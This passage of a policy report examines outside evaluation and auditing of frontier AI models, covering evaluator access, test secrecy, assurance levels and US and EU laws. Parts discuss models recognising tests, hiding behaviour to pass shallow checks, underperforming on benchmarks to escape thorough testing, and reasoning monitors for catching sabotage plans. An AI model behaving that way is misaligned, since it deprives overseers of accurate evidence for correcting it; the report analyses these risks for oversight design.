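Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. METR concluded in its June report that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. The two views are compatible, because a model may be able to recognise a test without writing anything down, but planning complicated sabotage probably takes much more thought. Reading the reasoning may therefore remain a good way to catch such plans after it has stopped being a good way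 to detect test awareness.

### Why developers hold back

Developers most fear theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could then run the model without safeguards. They also want to protect trade secrets. Even token probabilities can let an outsider work out some of a model's dimensions, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Some test results are themselves dangerous, such as a working method for getting around a biological safeguard. Anthropic says it doesn't publish some of its safety information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

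Hurel and colleagues rated these risks for different kinds of access, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Ordinary queries and evaluation results were among the least dangerous, although someone can use many queries to train an imitation of the model.

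In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had handed out copies, whereas testers can study activations on the developer's servers. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve evaluators. They call their ratings indicative, and Google, which has an interest in the answer, supported the project. The small number of leaks is also weak evidence that deep access is safe, because so few evaluators have had it.

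Attackers do target evaluators. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

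The remaining objection is the expense to the company. Staff have to build the interfaces, vet the testers and answer their questions, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. A longer test may delay the release, or the model may change so much during testing that the result no longer applies. These expenses are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a company can reduce them by building the interface once and reusing it.

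### Letting testers in safely

The simplest solution is for testers to work on site at the company. METR had a researcher working inside Anthropic for weeks before the larger team arrived in October. The company can provide temporary accounts, keep documents in a reading room and log what visitors do. Apollo Research, summarising a 2024 paper on white-box audits, also mentions letting evaluators view weights in a secure room like those governments use for classified material. On-site work protects secrets well, but it suits a few large organisations better than a university group on another continent. It also lets the company watch everything the testers do.

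Testers can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Hurel and colleagues propose combining such technical controls with staged access. Testers would pass a security assessment, get only the access their test requires, and lose it automatically when the agreed period ends. They would also have a set number of hours to tell the developer about any dangerous capabilities they find.

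Staged access works well when testers know in advance what they need, but an investigator trying to find out why an agent misbehaved usually doesn't know. Granting deeper access only after a shallow test finds something suspicious also fails when a model hides its behaviour, because that model will pass the shallow test. Testers assessing the risk of loss of control therefore need some deep access from the start, at least for a sample of models.

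*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a more ambitious arrangement in which the model runs on confidential-computing hardware, designed to keep data secret even from whoever operates the machine. Evaluators would use a standard interface to study the model's internal signals without seeing its weights, and the system would limit how much information they could take away. The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but someone still has to build and test the part designed for evaluations. Until then, on-site work is the more realistic option.

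### Protecting the test questions

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. The questions have to stay out of models' training data, and those about weapons may be too dangerous to share.

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap, as they do when a tester needs activations that the company wants to hide. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if

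*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅.

The second overlap comes from the developer's need to know that testers are staying within the agreed limits. The developer usually checks this by logging their requests, which contain the test questions. Some companies promise not to keep such logs, but evaluators can't verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

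Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need a detector. The comparison shows what a dishonest company could do, but it isn't evidence that any AI developer has done it.

A neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets and tell each only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, have so far been used to protect only the model. Secure hardware could protect both the model and the evaluator, but in an early demonstration it handled only a simple benchmark and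 revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Secrecy about test methods also makes it harder for the developer to help testers. After ARC, METR's predecessor, tested an Anthropic model, company researchers wrote in 2023 that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer knows. A sensible compromise is for testers to share the software setup and practice questions with the developer but keep the scored questions private.

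### Testers nobody invited

Many people test models without any agreement with the developer. If the weights are public, they can study a model's internals, and much of the evidence that white-box methods find hidden behaviour comes from such models. These testers still know little about how the company trained the model, and running a large one is expensive.

Uninvited testers of a closed model have only the public product, and a realistic attack on its safeguards usually breaks the terms of use. The company could close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October wanted such protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued there that the law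 should explicitly protect research into discrimination and harmful content, since existing protections were written for software security.

Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that there are settled rules in software security about whom to tell and when, while AI researchers mostly just published a paper. A flaw in one model may affect every company that builds on it, so telling only the developer may not be enough. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system of coordinated disclosure that includes a way to settle disputes about whether something is a flaw, which is often harder to tell for a biased answer than for a software bug.

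The main objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Companies could require testers to register first, but a company that ran the register could turn away its critics, so an independent body would be better. A company's promise would also not bind public prosecutors, which is a reason to put the protection in law. Hurel and colleagues also recommend safe-harbour clauses, but in contracts with evaluators the developer has already agreed to let in.

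## Against what standards are models and companies judged?

People who call for AI "standards" can mean rules for running and reporting a test, a limit on how dangerous a result may be, or qualifications for assessors. In a driving test, these would be the examiner's marking sheet, the number of faults that fails a candidate, and the examiner's licence. A company that says it follows a standard may mean only that it ran and reported its tests properly, whatever they found.

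By late 2026, agreement was strongest on how to run simple automated tests and much weaker on which results are too dangerous. There was no generally accepted qualification for assessing frontier models.

### How to run and report a test

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of a voluntary guide, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals only with automated benchmarks, but CAISI expects to write voluntary guides for other kinds of test.

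Ten governments built on that draft in July, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It tells them to define what they are measuring before they start, and to check that a test is neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart. They should always score answers the same way, but may prompt models differently to find the most each can do. If they change the prompts or the scoring rules, they should record each change and its effect. When an AI model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of the marks.

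This is sensible advice, but the document leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of what a model tends to do, and uplift trials with human participants. These methods are the most directly relevant to biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow every step and still not know whether a score is alarming.

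NIST has separately published statistical guidance, AI 800-3, on how uncertain a benchmark score is. A model that answers 80 per cent of a 198-question test correctly could have a true success rate of about 74 to 86 per cent on similar questions, so a rival's score of 83 per cent would be weak evidence that the rival is better. NIST uses data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show that generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), a family of statistical models that can allow for some questions being harder than others, often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

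Another NIST draft, from August 2026, helps organisations design their own assessments. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method that avoids one-size-fits-all tests. That may suit a hospital choosing software, but it is less useful for comparing frontier developers, because each could design a different test.

Reporting standards are also voluntary. GovAI compared three company reports from 2025 with the STREAM standard and found large gaps in all of them. Evaluators may have good reasons to omit some details. According to a summary by the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute's position is that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related datasets and working attacks on safeguards. Under such a rule, a company could keep its test questions secret but would struggle to justify withholding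 its elicitation methods or its danger threshold.

### Which results are too dangerous

Developers set most of the important thresholds themselves, in their safety frameworks. Fortune (2026) objected in August that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing. The laws passed so far mostly use numbers such as computing power or revenue to determine which developers they cover, then leave each developer to define a dangerous result. The main exception is the NSA's classified cyber threshold, which outsiders can't apply. It only identifies models for the government to examine and doesn't determine which ones are unacceptable.

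The thresholds for automated AI research show how much wording can matter. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of development that it can attribute to AI. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a much higher bar for its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. That speed would have to last for several months.

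METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, largely because of AI. Anthropic's threshold falls inside that range, so it is uncertain whether its models meet it. The whole range is far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's threshold, so Anthropic's models would fairly clearly not meet that one, unless they already counted as superhuman researchers. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from its own progress in 2024. Anthropic's models might still meet OpenAI's lower "High" threshold, which requires a model to be as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

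Either wording is reasonable, since a low threshold gives an earlier warning and crossing a high one is better evidence of a real emergency. But a company that has crossed its threshold doesn't necessarily have more dangerous models than one that hasn't, because its threshold may just be lower.

Developers and governments can disagree even when they accept the same facts. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Anthropic replied that the technique in question was not dangerous, that rival models could do the same, and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The piece criticizes the lack of a neutral way to settle the dispute.

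A neutral test would have helped only partly. Anthropic's point about rivals is about the danger its model adds to what is already available, while the government may have cared about the total danger. Counting only added danger is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer does it, each can match the others' most dangerous model and then go slightly further, without any single step looking serious. A threshold therefore has to state what the danger is measured against, as well as how much is allowed.

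Agreement on standards is unlikely soon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about what the key risks are or how they might arise.

### How much an audit can establish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the most detailed attempt to grade assessments. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe only what testers can see.

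| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | The whole company | The whole company, including its hardware, on the assumption that it may be trying to deceive them |
| Time | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Continuous |
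| Access | Queries to several versions; unedited reasoning; filters that auditors can switch off; a few internal documents | Some view of the model's internals; safety documents; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Full white-box access; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings and chips at short notice |
| What they can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence; selective reporting of results; differences between policy and practice | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
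| What they can miss | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in what auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2 they rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and verify most of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. At AAL-3 they watch the company make major decisions. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat, and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

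Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, and money is likely to be less scarce than skilled auditors and the technology to protect company secrets. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon.

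In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and noted that some other industries would not count it as an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's ten-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September was at the short end of AAL-1. Its 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research pace, which used internal records and staff interviews, looks closer to AAL-2, but it addressed only one question and did not verify a full safety case. There has also been some technical progress. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

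The scale helps stop a company from passing off a three-week test as a thorough audit, but it doesn't set a pass mark. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company had met its safety framework, even if that framework was lenient. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to work.

### Who is competent to judge

From AAL-2 upwards, the scale calls for accredited auditors, but the accreditation programme is only a proposal in the same paper. It would have different tiers and specialties, since an expert on pathogens may know little about protecting a model from theft. The independence rules get stricter at each level. AAL-2 requires auditors to have varied sources of income and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

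The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address both evaluators' competence and their dependence on developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the same problem.

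The gap has become urgent in the United States, where the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her criticism of the accord is fair. She suggests that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

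Desai also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and evidence. An accountant can establish whether managers followed the release checklist, but probably not whether a virology score is alarming. A machine-learning researcher may understand the score but not know how to check the company's controls. A frontier audit needs both kinds of expertise, so accrediting people for particular tasks makes more sense than creating a single qualification.

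Good assessors can still work within a bad system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes eight conditions that outside assessment must meet to be effective. The center, a digital-rights non-profit, fears that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

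Some evidence supports the second concern. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that company policies and laws cover, and found that the EU's Code of Practice fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. California's and New York's frontier laws fully cover only information security, and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor could do excellent work under those laws without examining these social harms, which have led to many of the lawsuits against AI companies.

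### Who should write the standards

Developers know their models best and can update standards quickly, but they have the most to gain from weak standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

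The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others wrote to the Senate on 16 September to ask for mandatory safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They want government, "not AI companies", to set the standards, and argue that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The brokers' regulator needs approval from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, for most of its rules. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation but would need final government approval for its standards. But approving a rule gives officials less influence than writing it, because they can only react to what the body proposes. If the industry chooses most of the experts, the government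 may never see a stricter alternative.

Evaluators have the most experience of how tests go wrong, so they should have a large role in writing test methods, but they are less suited to writing rules about their own independence. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An outsider would have had less reason to leave donors out of the standard.

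Professional bodies have dealt with similar conflicts before. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends that associations of assessors vet their members, investigate complaints and expel rule-breakers. Accountants have started to adapt their methods. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC now offer a combined check of a company's security controls and its AI agents, with new tests every quarter. However, professional bodies need a settled profession, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

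State working groups can hold public hearings and include people with no stake in the industry. But they usually can't see classified information about threats, and a developer might face a different standard in every state. In its letter, the coalition asks Congress to set a strong minimum standard and let states add to it, which would still allow some differences between states.

Security agencies have the classified information but tend to keep their standards secret too. Other evaluators can't use a definition of "too dangerous" that is kept secret. In a letter to President Trump, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the administration to publish its framework for testing frontier models and develop it openly.

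Dividing the work of setting standards would be better than giving it all to one group. Evaluators and measurement scientists can write the test methods. Elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would bear the risk can vote them out, and security agencies should advise them. A body that neither developers nor evaluators control should accredit the assessors.

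### Too early or too late

New York City's experience shows the risk of writing a specific measure into law. Since 2023 the city has enforced a law that requires employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but the city law only requires employers to publish the ratio.

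*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only race and gender. Its researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools. The law did create a market for auditors, and the case is better evidence against a narrow measure that employers can easily avoid than against acting early.

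Tests of frontier models go out of date much faster than hiring statistics. If a law had adopted Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, it would now flag every leading model, and regulators would learn almost nothing from it about which ones to worry about.

Waiting to set an outside standard also has drawbacks, because without one an auditor can only check whether a company kept its own promises. Audits would then encourage vague safety frameworks, since a company that promised "appropriate" measures will almost certainly pass, while one that promised something specific may fail. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028. That leaves about a year to write a better standard.

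Habits may also become hard to change before then. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure shape what regulators can realistically demand later. If the auditors that companies hire in December 2026 spend three weeks querying a model and call the result an audit, regulators may find it difficult to ask for more. This is a good reason to publish provisional standards now, even if some turn out to be wrong.

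A standard is less likely to lock in a bad measure if it states what a test must achieve without naming the test. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach, according to the international network's guide. The Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of how testers ran the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Rules that require testers to log every run, identify the exact version tested and report unfavourable results should also remain useful as tests change. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also calls for evidence that an assurance method causes the improvements it is meant to produce. Few AI standards could meet that requirement yet, which is a reason to put benchmarks and numerical thresholds in a separate document with a fixed review date, so that a technical body can replace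 them without waiting for a legislature.

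## What do laws and bills require, and whom do they cover?

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. But none of the three states with frontier AI laws (Illinois, California and New York) requires outside testing of each model. The European Union comes closer, though its code allows developers some exceptions. A bill in Congress would make the largest companies hire licensed assessors and would stop states from requiring such audits themselves.

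### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

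A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and be truthful about all of this. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them.

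The act does not require an outside test of each model. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report on each model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report that no outsiders were involved and still comply, unless its framework had promised to involve them. The auditor can check that the tests took place if the framework promises an outside test of every model, but will rarely find a violation if it promises one only "when available and feasible", as OpenAI's framework did.

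The act lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, including danger thresholds, protection of model weights against theft, and models that evade oversight while the company uses them internally. An auditor can fault a framework that leaves one out. But the act lets developers choose their own thresholds, so an auditor who thinks a threshold is recklessly high has no clear legal basis for calling it a violation.

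Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its client advice *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects these rules to limit the choice of auditors significantly at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence.

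Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether the rule excludes a consultancy that earns money by helping clients use the developer's models. Donations from a developer's employees, which have made up much of Transluce's income, seem to be allowed, since the money doesn't come from the developer.

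The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid copying or even note-taking. The act doesn't mention access to the model or to staff. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about the model requires running it, but the developer could dispute that.

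The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

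Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version. This is a serious weakness because the officials who enforce the law may be unable to check whether a developer has hidden an important finding.

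Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost about $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as it risked in penalties. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the penalty would. A developer also faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, so a report that documents a breach could give the attorney general grounds to sue.

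### Other state laws

Illinois otherwise follows two earlier laws, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027). Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives some different figures for New York, such as a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but these seem to come from the RAISE Act before it was amended.

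California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, which Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment". Neither state requires an audit. Public disclosure gives developers some incentive to use outside testers, because customers and journalists can compare a company that reports no outside testing with its rivals. But the incentive is weak, because a company can describe its use of outsiders vaguely.

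Other state measures focus on the assessors. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs) but, as Kalkar and colleagues note, doesn't require developers to use one. California's AB 1405 covers registration of AI auditors, and Virginia's HB 797 is another early effort to set standards for outside assessors.

These measures could help where the Illinois act is vague. A developer might cite its auditor's California designation as evidence of "demonstrated competence", although the act doesn't say that this would be enough. A designation has little value to an auditor without customers who need it, and the Illinois law will create some of those customers from 2028.

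### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

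Signatories of the Code agree to test their models and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. The evaluations cover the Code's specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This is much closer to a required outside test of each model than anything in the state laws.

Under one of two exceptions, the developer can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The developer shows this partly with lightweight benchmarks, on which the new model should score no higher than the old one. This resembles two-stage testing in which the developer runs the first stage, so a model that underperforms on the quick benchmarks could escape the thorough test. The developer must also have no reason to think that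 other changes have made the model riskier, which helps only if the developer looks for such reasons.

The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The rule is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering poor terms or asking for unusual qualifications. The EU AI Office's work on what makes an evaluator qualified could make that harder.

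The Code isn't law, so the European Commission enforces the duties in the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign the Code must show in another way that it meets those duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could reach €600 million, hundreds of times the highest penalty in Illinois. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by the company.

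### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Scott Franklin, who says it targets only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

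The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report with each new model. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. These requirements are similar to those in the Illinois law, but the Act gives auditors a clearer right of access to staff and systems. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

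The top tier is for developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. In addition to the annual audit, they would have to hire an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The annual auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while the IVO would judge whether the promises and the safeguards are good enough. It would examine the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, and would cover models that the company uses only internally.

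An IVO must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate changes before officials see it. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. If an IVO concludes that a new ability or a change to a model has made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it must report this within seven days. The government can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings.

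Even under this arrangement, the bill requires only regular assessment of the developer, not an outside test before each release. A company could release a model a month after one report and five months before the next. An IVO could test every new model if its approved methods called for it.

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives a year through medical research but had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed a million people. The expected death toll is 1,000 a year, so the model would appear to pass. Many people would reject that tradeoff, especially if the benefits went mostly to others. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well. The bill leaves much of this judgement to private firms, although the government would approve their methods and set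 minimum requirements.

An IVO would also face conflicting incentives. The developer chooses and pays the IVO, which gives it a reason to be lenient. But an IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This encourages caution, and perhaps a habit of listing every conceivable weakness. The bill also makes IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without immunity, but losing a licence is a small punishment for negligence that contributes to a disaster.

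The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States might argue that their existing obligations aren't "new", but the ban on enforcing such rules suggests that the sponsors intend to displace the Illinois audit and the core of the California and New York laws. California's IVO designation might survive, since it imposes no obligations on developers. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws, such as those against fraud.

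This ban would protect every AI developer, including those too small for the federal audit. Illinois could require an audit of a company that spent $800 million on AI over three years, had $600 million in revenue last year and trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The FRONTIER Act would not require one and would apparently stop Illinois from requiring one. Congress could close this gap by letting states require audits of developers that the federal audit doesn't cover.

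Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said on 15 September that the company supports "parts of" the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The bill would also replace several state regimes with a single federal one, which could save OpenAI money, so its support is only weak evidence that the audits would be demanding.

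Most of the recorded opposition was to the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The newer FRONTIER Act displaces a narrower set of state laws, which critics of the freeze may prefer, but it does so with no expiry date, which they may consider worse.

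The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 other AI bills, or versions of them, over the summer, and that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

### Which developers the thresholds catch

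| Law or bill | Training threshold (operations) | Company threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Same as Illinois | None required, but developers must describe their use of third parties |
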